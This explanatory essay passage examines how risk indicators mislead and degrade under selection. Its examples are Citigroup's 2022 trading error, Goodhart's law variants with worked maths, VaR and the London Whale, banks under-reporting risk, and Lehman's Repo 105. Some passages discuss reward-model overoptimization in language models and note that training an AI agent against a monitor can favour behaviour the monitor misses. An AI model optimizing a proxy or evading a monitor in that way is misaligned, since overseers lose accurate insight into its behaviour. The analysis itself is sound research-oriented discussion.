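The two regulators give different figures for the size of the erroneous order. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that orders worth $196 billion entered the algorithmic system, while the FCA (2024), in a press release, says that controls blocked $255 billion and $189 billion went to the algorithm. The $7 billion difference is the value of seven orders that the system rejected because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The regulators also report the hard limits differently, with 65 warnings in one notice and 58 blocked orders in the other, but both counts can be right if some orders broke more than one limit. The second pop-up and the firm's $48 million loss appear only in the FCA's notice.

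### The alerts nobody acted on

The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the whole day, which limited the damage. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Two teams were supposed to notice this kind of trading as it happened.

The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave, and a member of another desk was covering for it. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on that desk's monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The screen made it possible to see that they all came from one trader, but nobody passed the alerts on. When the market fell, the desk called other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why.

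The second team used a system that filtered alerts before displaying them, and it removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The remaining eight covered only a small part of the money involved. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

One of the automatic controls was also out of date. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup raised this threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

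The trader found the mistake by accident. At 09:07 they opened a separate screen that measured the exposure of their trading books, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. They expected a long exposure of $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a short exposure of $800 million, growing fast and concentrated in European stocks. They cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

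This screen succeeded where the others failed, probably for two reasons. It measured the exposure that the trades were creating, whereas the value field had only repeated the number of units the trader had typed. The trader also expected a specific figure, which the error could not produce on this screen because even the direction of the exposure was wrong. On the order screen, the displayed number had matched the expected one by coincidence.

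### Would a safe day have looked any different?

At each of these steps, the overseer saw something that a much smaller risk could also have produced. The table describes the recurring faults in the same terms.

| Fault | What the display showed | What else would have looked the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command shown for state | A signal to close the valve | A valve that had closed |
| Missing limit | A position with no limit beside it | An account with a high enough limit |
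| Plausible default value | −58,000,000 | The expected value of a $58 million sale |
| Delay | An out-of-date exposure figure | An account that had stopped growing |
| Truncation | The first 18 warnings | Any order with at least 18 warnings |
| Alerts not ranked by size | The next alert in the queue | A queue of minor problems |

The clearest example of the last fault is an earlier incident at Citigroup. In May 2018 a client was moving a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its limit of €20 million. The monitoring screen did not link the two rejections or rank alerts by value, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares. They found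 the rejected sale only after the closing auction ended. The unmatched purchase had pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

Ranking by value would probably have helped, because it would have put two orders for the same number of the same shares next to each other. Citigroup's review called for it. But ranking could easily have failed in 2022, because the system couldn't calculate a value for the one warning that covered the whole basket. If the software put missing values last, that warning would have been at the bottom of the list.

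Users can also learn to ignore a display. Linklaters suggests that the order system may have trained traders to click through its warnings, and some evidence supports this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of pop-up, which contained a warning about a real fault. The trader explained afterwards that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with data and prices. An internal audit that August had found that managers were not monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits. Citigroup therefore had little idea how often its warnings changed a trader's decision.

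A screen with no alerts can be just as misleading, because it looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the alerts are disabled. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some duplicate checks in the system that passes orders to exchanges, and a software bug also disabled the check for repeated orders. In May the system began to send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The teams watching the algorithm received no alert, because the check that would have raised it was off. The exchange noticed the problem first. The original order had generated 1,066,493 others by the time Citigroup cancelled it.

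In the Prudential Regulation Authority's account, the case closest to target pressure involves an automatic system for quoting prices to clients. Traders changed the system's limit on trade size about 985 times in just over a year without the approval the firm's rules required. Only 31 of the changes raised it, and the traders did not know they needed approval, so the changes do not look like an attempt to escape the limit.

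Senior managers had their own indicator, the share of controls that internal auditors judged effective. Three audits of different parts of the equities business in 2018 gave scores of 88%, 79% and 78%. Three more in 2020 gave 66%, 67% and 61%. The score for the business where the 2022 error took place fell from 79% to 61%. Part of that fall may reflect a wider test, since the 2020 audit covered 31 controls and the 2018 audit only 19. Even so, the decline was a potential warning sign about 18 months before the error.

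But a score like this has the same weakness as a position count. The 79% matches 15 effective controls out of 19, with each control counting once however much money it protects. The score also leaves out any control the firm has never built, unless the auditors record the gap as a failure. If all 31 controls had passed in 2020, the score would have been 100%, and the London desk could still have had no hard limit on the value of a basket.

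## Why does an indicator weaken once people or systems select by it?

The light at Three Mile Island and the order screen at Citigroup misled people who were only reading them, but firms also use indicators to choose between options. Suppose a trading firm tests 100 strategies and puts its money in the one with the lowest displayed risk. Choosing the strategy this way is enough to make its risk figure less trustworthy, even if the indicator is right on average and nobody has tampered with it.

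*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimizing a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. It describes four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. The strategy with the lowest displayed risk is probably safer than average, but measurement error has probably also made it look safer than it is.

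In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme values of the indicator, where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the firm looks for strategies whose value fluctuates least from day to day. Over the usual range, small fluctuations go with small losses. But the lowest readings may belong to strategies whose assets hardly trade, so the screen keeps showing an old price. Sometimes the relationship changes at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In other cases the rule was always a simplification. Doubling a small position about doubles the loss, but doubling a very large one can more than double it, because selling the position moves the price.

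Causal Goodhart happens when the overseer's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the risk. On calm days the dashboard shows few alerts and the account loses little, because calm markets cause both. If the risk manager raises the alert thresholds, the alert count falls but the losses stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training language models against a learned score, gives answer length as another example. Longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. In the paper's experiments, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

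In adversarial Goodhart, the indicator weakens because of someone whose goals differ from the overseer's. A developer who knows how the firm chooses can test 20 equally risky versions of a strategy and submit the one with the lowest risk reading. On average, that reading will be too low by about 1.9 standard deviations of the measurement error. The developer hasn't lied, but if every developer does this, the 100 strategies the firm sees have already been selected from 2,000. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this group, along with "cobra effects", in which the overseer's own reward creates the motive.

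### The safest-looking of 100 strategies

The regressional case has an exact formula. Let R be a strategy's true risk relative to the average strategy, so a negative value means safer than average. The screen shows M = R + E, where E is an error. Assume that R and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their variances are a and b respectively.

To predict R from a reading, look for a multiple k such that R − kM, the part the prediction misses, has no correlation with M. The covariance of R and M is a, because the error is independent of the risk, and the variance of M is a + b. The covariance of R − kM with M is therefore a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). With bell curves, zero correlation means independence, so the missed part averages zero at every reading. The average true risk of strategies that show a reading of m is then:

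E[R | M = m] = m × a / (a + b)

Suppose the error varies as much as the true risk, with a = b = 1. The formula then halves every reading. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The strategy that looks safest therefore has a reading about 3.5 units below average, but its true risk is only about 1.8 units below average, because half of the measured difference is error.

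| Strategies compared | Lowest displayed risk | True risk of that strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| 100 | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | −5.4 | −2.7 |

When a firm searches more widely, it finds a safer strategy, but the metric also overstates that strategy's safety by more. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both are right, because the firm can't remove the gap between measured and actual safety, but it can predict the gap and shrink the reading accordingly.

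Shrinking can also change which strategy wins. Suppose one strategy has a short record, an error variance of 1 and a reading of −3, while another has a longer record, an error variance of 0.25 and a reading of −2. The formula multiplies the first reading by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, which gives −1.5 and −1.6, so the second strategy is the better choice despite its less impressive reading. However, the firm has to know the variances, and the correction fails if developers have already picked their luckiest test results, because the errors then no longer average zero.

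Selection also makes the indicator look less accurate than it is. If true risk and the indicator's error have equal variances, displayed and true risk have a correlation of 0.71 across all strategies, but only about 0.30 among the safest-looking 1%. The correlation is lower because those strategies span a narrower range of displayed risk. An overseer who examines only the approved strategies might conclude that the indicator has broken down, even though it works as well as before.

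Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the strong assumption of independence. If the true quantity and the error have covariance c, the multiplier becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which stays positive because they assume that the true quantity varies more than the error. The correlation among the selected items still fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but the true quantity keeps improving. They call this outcome "benign Goodhart".

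Without that condition the multiplier can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, and the safest-looking strategies are riskier than average. But a + c is also the covariance between the reading and the true risk, so the two were negatively correlated before anyone selected by the indicator. When the true risk and the error jointly follow a bell curve, stricter selection can't make a helpful indicator harmful.

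### When a few errors are very large

Errors with other distributions can also weaken an indicator once people select by it. Suppose a firm scores strategies for safety from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. The score is exact except for one strategy in 1,000, chosen at random, where the system misses some holdings and adds 100 points. The correlation between the score and true safety is 0.99.

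| Strategies the firm accepts | Their average true safety |
| --- | --- |
| All | 50 |
| Top 10% | 94.6 |
| Top 3% | 96.9 |
| Top 1% | 94.6 |
| Top 0.2% | 75 |
| Top 0.1% | 50 |

Selecting strategies by score works very well until the firm accepts only the very highest scorers. The top 0.1% all owe their scores to scoring faults, so they are no safer than strategies picked at random.

In this example, all faults are the same size. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, larger errors keep turning up however high the firm sets its threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved several results about this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mostly for errors that are independent of the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is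 harmful.

Their explanation depends on how far a candidate overshoots the threshold. Suppose a poor strategy needs an error of at least x to pass. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the average excess beyond x is the same for every x. Good and poor strategies that pass then overshoot by the same amount on average, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. If errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the average excess grows with x. (With an exponent of 3.5, it is two-thirds of x.) Poor strategies need bigger errors to pass, so those that pass overshoot by more and score higher, on average, than good ones. If the goal has a fixed maximum, its average value first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to its level without selection.

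El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how strictly one can safely select. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, accepting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This limit is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is probably too cautious as a general rule. For the scoring example it gives a limit of 11%, though accepting 3% worked better. In one of their own cases, where the goal also followed a power law, harm appeared only when the share accepted was as small as about the top one in four million.

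The opposite happens if the true quantity has a heavier tail than the indicator's error. Among the top readings, the correlation between the indicator and the true quantity then approaches 1, because extreme readings mostly reflect extreme cases. True losses on trading accounts may well have such a tail. If so, a dashboard may be better at finding the most dangerous accounts than at certifying the safest.

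In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how developers train language models on a learned reward. They call a failure "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy rises without limit but the true value ends up no better than it was without optimization. They prove that selection above a threshold has this result if the true value and the error are independent, the true value has a finite average, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's. If the error is independent, its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper bound, selection instead raises the true value without limit.

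Even if a proxy's errors have light tails, stricter selection can stop raising the true value when the errors aren't independent of it. Kwa and colleagues describe a quantity that follows a standard bell curve and a proxy that is noisy for cases within one standard deviation of the average but exact for the rest. Very high readings then come almost entirely from ordinary cases with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected cases approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues put that limit at the average, but for their numbers it works out at one standard deviation above. In either case, stricter selection stops helping.

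Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where large errors tend to go with low true values, so stricter selection drives the true value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, lighter tails speed up the fall in this example. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the true value about a hundredfold when the error's exponent is 3, and about a thousandfold when it is 4, which means a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case where the true value has no minimum and falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. The error's tail is heaviest where the true value is lowest. A trading strategy that insures others against crashes is somewhat similar, because its record looks best when the screen may be most wrong.

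These theorems describe what happens as the reading improves without limit. An exposure figure can't fall below zero, so the theorems don't strictly apply to a screen that ranks strategies by low exposure. They fit a ranking by profit better, since profit has no such limit and financial returns have heavy tails. For an exposure screen, the more practical question is which strategies score near zero, and whether they do so because they hold little or because they hold positions the screen doesn't count.

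### How rewards move effort

So far the firm has only chosen among finished strategies, but people can also change what they do in response to the reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employee has limited effort, so working more on one task makes it harder to work on another. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed salary, even when it has a good objective measure and the employee responds strongly to bonuses. This assumes the employee does some useful work without a bonus.

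Suppose a salaried developer spends 20 hours a week reducing a program's exposure and 20 hours testing old code. The dashboard shows exposure, but nothing shows testing. If the firm adds a bonus for low exposure, the developer may move ten hours from testing to reducing exposure. The exposure reading stays accurate, but it becomes a worse proxy for the firm's total risk because less testing raises the chance of a software failure like Knight Capital's.

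The same reasoning applies when the other activity is lowering the reading without lowering the risk. Suppose lowering the true risk by x units, which also lowers the reading by x, costs the developer 2x² thousand dollars in effort. Lowering only the reading by y units costs ½y² thousand. The firm pays the developer $4,000 for each unit by which the reading falls. The developer continues each activity until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns, which happens at x = 1 and y = 4, so the reading falls by five units while the true risk falls by one.

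The bonus has still reduced the true risk. But suppose each unit of cosmetic improvement adds d units to that risk, perhaps because the developer moves positions to places nobody watches. The true risk then falls by 1 − 4d, so the bonus helps only if d is below a quarter, the ratio of the two costs. Doubling the bonus would double both activities without changing that condition.

If real improvements run out, a bigger bonus can raise the true risk even where a smaller one lowered it. Suppose only one unit of real improvement is available and d is 0.2. At $4,000 the true risk falls by 0.2 units. At $8,000 the developer still makes one unit of real improvement but eight of cosmetic, and the true risk rises by 0.6. The firm could instead make cosmetic work more expensive, for example by reading exposure at random times. If this makes cosmetic work 16 times as costly, then at the $4,000 bonus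 the reading falls by 1.25 units and the true risk by nearly as much.

Banks whose capital requirements depend on their own risk figures can lower those requirements either by holding less risk or by reporting less of it. Training an AI agent against a monitor can likewise favour either better behaviour or behaviour the monitor misses.

### Must every targeted measure fail?

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) defend a weaker claim about a much wider range of cases, from government targets to brain chemistry and animal courtship. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, but the proxy diverges only if nothing counterbalances or constrains that pressure. This divergence,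 which they call "proxy failure", can also be partial.

One of their examples is a 1902 campaign against rats in Hanoi. French colonial officials paid first for dead rats and later one cent for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats. In the terms of the bonus example, farming tails was cheap and also added to the rat problem. When the officials ended the scheme, breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged.

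This version of the thesis is more plausible than Strathern's but harder to test. If a targeted proxy remains reliable, defenders of the thesis can always say that some other pressure protected it. The thesis yields predictions only when someone identifies those pressures in advance, for instance by working out what it would take to fake the reading.

Based on the models in this section, a targeted proxy should stay useful if its errors are small, light-tailed and unrelated to the true quantity. If a few errors may be very large, the firm can still benefit by accepting a reasonable share of candidates instead of only the top scorer. If people respond to the target, the proxy should stay useful when real improvement is easier than faking and faking does little damage. The cost-of-living index that puzzled Campbell may have held up because no single shop or household can easily move it.

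Capping the reading is another option, because it limits how much one huge error can help a strategy. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses, which may matter most.

Several published replies to John and colleagues question how general their account is. *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (Pernu, 2024) argues that it isn't fully general and that whether a proxy has failed depends on how much of the system one looks at. A trading desk that meets its exposure target by passing risk to another desk has succeeded by its own measure, but the firm's total risk is unchanged. *Proxy failures in practice* (Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, 2024) finds the idea useful as long as it doesn't obscure other harmful effects of proxies. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological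 science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to understand and how faithful it is. Some of the loss of fidelity may therefore come from simplifying the measure, before anyone responds to it.

In *Proxy failure in academia*, Watve (2024) thinks the original article understates the problem. He describes players who reinforce one another's proxy failures and "predatory proxies" that destroy the goal itself. But he doesn't treat such failures as inevitable, since he wants academics to avoid them through better design. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) respond in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that the replies confirmed their main proposition and that quite a few proposed solutions or ways to reduce the harm. That is fair, but we can't tell from a collection of failures how often targeted proxies keep working.

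*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, an earlier paper by Braganza, argues that any proxy becomes a target once people compete on it. If a firm gives more money to strategies with low displayed risk, low displayed risk becomes a target for its developers, and the firm can't avoid the problem by calling it something else.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) take the most pessimistic view. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" if developers keep optimizing general-purpose AI systems. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions and that nobody can know the relevant tails in advance. That uncertainty justifies caution, but it doesn't by itself make the harmful case more likely than the benign one. Their better argument is that a training objective leaves many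 things people care about unconstrained, so the gap between the objective and the developers' intentions can grow in many ways.

The limited evidence on tails is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the rewards were broadly consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models made the true results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true quality of the answers, though they don't rule out heavy tails that their search missed.

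## What happens when limits and capital depend on a displayed risk figure?

Regulators set part of a large bank's required capital using a risk figure that the bank calculates itself. This capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Holding more of it is costly, so a bank gains when the figure falls, like the developer with a bonus for low exposure. For trading, the figure has long been value-at-risk, or VaR.

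### How to calculate VaR

Suppose the risk manager at the trading firm wants a one-day 99% VaR, the loss that the account should exceed on only 1% of days. The system calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, then sorts the results from worst to best. The VaR is the sixth-worst result, because the holdings would have lost more than that on five days, which is 1% of 500.

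The calculation ignores how much more they would have lost. Here are two invented accounts:

| | Account A | Account B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixth-worst day (the VaR) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Five worst days | $21,000 to $32,000 | $60,000 to $900,000 |
| Average of the five worst days | $25,000 | $300,000 |

Account A might hold ordinary shares, while Account B might have sold put options that lose money only in a crash. The last row shows the expected shortfall, which is the mean loss over the worst 1% of days. It distinguishes the two accounts, which VaR does not.

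A VaR limit can even favor the riskier choice. Suppose a bet earns $1,000 on 99.2% of days and loses $100,000 on the other 0.8%. Because the loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days, the bet's 99% VaR is zero. If the program places two independent bets like this, the chance that at least one loses is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, and the VaR rises to $99,000. If it doubles the first bet instead, the VaR stays at zero, although a bad day now loses $200,000. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the doubled bet as riskier, at about $160,000 compared with $100,000 for the two separate bets.

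VaR also depends on the analyst's assumptions. A quicker method assumes that results follow a bell curve and multiplies the daily standard deviation by 2.33. For the earlier account with $1 million in 20 equal positions, this gives about $17,700 if the assumed correlation between positions is 0.1 and about $44,300 if it is 0.9. The analyst can therefore more than halve the reported risk by assuming a lower correlation, without changing any positions.

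The capital rule magnifies the effect of such choices. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the requirement as essentially the 99% ten-day VaR times a multiplier of between three and four. Banks typically get the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10, about 3.16. At the minimum multiplier of three, a one-day VaR of $100 million required about $949 million of capital, and each dollar off that VaR reduced the requirement by about $9.50. A lower VaR could lead to a higher multiplier later, but only if the bank's losses exceeded it too often.

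### The London Whale

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In one portfolio, it traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. In 2012 the positions grew so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, the trader behind them, the London Whale, and the portfolio lost about $6.2 billion. The fullest public accounts are *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the report that the bank's own task force published in January 2013.

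The first pressure on the office came late in 2011, when the bank told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Regulators use this total, in which riskier assets count for more, to calculate how much capital a bank needs. A bank usually reduces the total by getting rid of risky positions. According to the subcommittee, the traders instead bought new positions meant to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net notional value roughly tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and its risk-weighted assets went up.

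In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the office back within its limit without any reduction in its positions.

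The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's review partly blamed the loss on a formula error that lowered VaR. The task force explained that the spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that goes from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give a change of about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change that passed through the formula, and with it the apparent volatility. That could account for much of the drop in VaR, though the office also expected the new method to give lower figures.

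The bank had other warnings besides VaR. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. By mid-April the portfolio was more than 1,000% over a limit on how much it could lose from a small rise in the cost of credit insurance. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a bad year, a figure that a senior risk officer in the office dismissed as "garbage". The office seems to have treated its limits as soft limits, so an accurate VaR might have changed little, although it would have removed one reassuring number. JPMorgan told investors in April that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

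The evidence on motive is mixed. Investigators documented that the office wanted a lower VaR and pressed for quick approval of the new model while the office was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that this pressure had hurried the bank's model reviewers, and thought it may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The subcommittee treated the new model as a way around the limit. But the staff had other reasons to change models. They believed the old one overstated the risk, and they needed a new one for revised Basel rules (the international standards for bank capital). Nobody has shown that the formula error was deliberate.

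JPMorgan's first detailed account of the losses, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), called the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. The bank admitted serious failings in its controls when it settled with the SEC in 2013. American prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses by overvaluing positions, a separate matter from the VaR model, but dropped the charges in 2017.

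The case involved several kinds of failure. The formula error was bad measurement. The purchases meant to reduce risk-weighted assets are a better example of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the traders acted to improve a number and made the portfolio more dangerous. The change of model is another example if its purpose was to get under the limit, but the published evidence doesn't quite settle that.

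### Do banks report less risk when capital is short?

Begley and colleagues looked for such behaviour across the industry, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. For each quarter they counted "exceptions", the days when a bank lost more than its reported VaR.

A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so it should still have an exception on only one day in 100, or about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Extra exceptions mean that the VaR was too low, whatever the size of the bank's positions.

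The overall average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what the models predicted. But the exceptions were concentrated in 2007–2009, a pattern much like that of the trading account with five stressed days. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Anyone who checked VaR before the crisis would have concluded that banks were overstating their risk.

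Some of that rise reflects changed conditions, because models built on data from calm years were bound to perform poorly in a crisis. To separate this from the effect of capital, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. A bank with a true one-day VaR of $100 million would then be required to hold about $190 million less capital.

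The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses and at banks whose share prices had just fallen, which would have found it harder to raise money. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. These results are consistent with a deliberate choice, but they could also mean that weak banks had worse models, which failed when markets turned.

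Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using the penalty rules. Regulators put banks with up to four exceptions in a year in a green zone, those with five to nine in a yellow zone and those with ten or more in a red zone. A bank near the top of the green zone has a strong reason to report cautiously, because one more exception could bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above and just below the line probably have models of about the same quality, so a sudden jump in exceptions at the line would point to incentives.

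They found a jump. Banks with two or three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while banks with four to seven averaged 2.48. However, this comparison rests on only 24 observations in the whole yellow group. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had five is likely to have more even if it is trying to report honestly. Together with the other results, the jump makes the incentive explanation more likely than not, but it is hard to tell a sudden jump from a steep slope in a sample this small.

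A bank might lower its VaR without an obvious lie by choosing favourable modelling assumptions. The study found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely at banks with low equity, which suggests that they used their freedom to choose volatility assumptions. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined modelling choices directly and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of past data. Banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods, though each choice may have been defensible by itself.

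### German loans with two prices for the same risk

Lending offers another test, because a bank both estimates a borrower's chance of default and sets an interest rate. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to model-based capital rules in stages. Loans under the new rules therefore existed alongside loans under the old ones, which did not tie capital to the bank's own estimate of default.

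The banks' models under-predicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default each, the bank would have expected 20 defaults and seen 25 to 30. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more and lost more money, yet they carried lower risk weights and so needed less capital. A related paper on German lending, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in default estimates for loans under the traditional approach, which makes a general failure to foresee defaults a less likely explanation.

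Behn and colleagues found that banks reported low risk estimates to the regulator for loans made under the model-based approach but charged higher interest rates on them, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier. This could be innocent, since loan officers may notice things that a model leaves out, and the people who set prices may not have talked to the people who built the models. But a 2021 version of the paper adds that under-reporting was greater at banks that gained more from it, which is harder to explain by innocent error. Neither this study nor the one on VaR can establish what any particular banker intended, but together they make it quite likely that tying capital to a bank's own estimates lowers those estimates.

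### Numbers that count on one day a quarter

Some banks have lowered a risk figure by changing what they held on reporting dates. Lehman Brothers did this before it failed in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in its bankruptcy, described the method in a 2010 report.

Lehman often borrowed through repos, in which a firm hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet and the debt appears there too. In the version Lehman called Repo 105, it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded the deal as a sale, which removed the securities from its balance sheet. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

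| Quarter end | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Net leverage here is roughly the firm's assets, excluding some low-risk ones, divided by its shareholders' capital. Investors and rating agencies watched it closely, and a reported fall from 15.4 to 12.1 looked like rapid progress. Leverage would have dropped to 13.9 anyway, so much of the fall was real, but the reported level was too low.

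Lehman's motive is much clearer than JPMorgan's. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, Lehman staff called it window dressing in emails, and Valukas found that its purpose was to shrink the reported balance sheet. This is a direct case of Goodhart's law, and the developers with the five o'clock bonus used the same trick.

Banks can improve a quarter-end figure without dubious accounting by briefly borrowing less. Benjamin Munyan, in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), found that banks from outside the United States cut their borrowing in one large American repo market by an average of $170 billion, about a tenth of the market, at the end of each quarter, then brought it back. Many European banks calculated their leverage ratio from quarter-end snapshots, which were accurate but covered only a few days a year. American banks had to use averages over the quarter, so they had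 less to gain from a brief cut.

### When many firms obey the same number

The figures discussed so far understate the risk, but even an accurate figure can become wrong when enough firms act on it, because their reactions change the market it describes. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin made this point in *Endogenous Risk* (2003).

They illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge in London, a footbridge that opened in June 2000 and closed within days because it swayed. When the bridge moved slightly sideways, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. A thousand people walking independently would almost never fall into step, so an engineer who assumed independence would have put the chance of this happening close to zero.

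A VaR limit can coordinate traders in the same way. Suppose 50 firms each hold $1 billion of the same shares, which have a daily volatility of 1%. The bell-curve method gives each firm a VaR of $23.3 million, and suppose this is also its hard limit. If the volatility estimate rises to 1.25%, each firm may hold only $800 million and has to sell $200 million. If every $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.2%, one firm's sale would barely move the price, but the $10 billion that all 50 have to sell lowers it by 2%.

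That fall then enters the volatility estimate. A common formula gives the latest day a 6% weight in the estimate of variance, so the fall would raise estimated volatility to about 1.31% and force the firms to sell nearly another $1 billion. This second round of sales is much smaller than the first, but the rounds could grow in a thinner market or with a formula that reacts faster. Nobody has misreported anything, and each firm has reduced its own risk as its limit requires.

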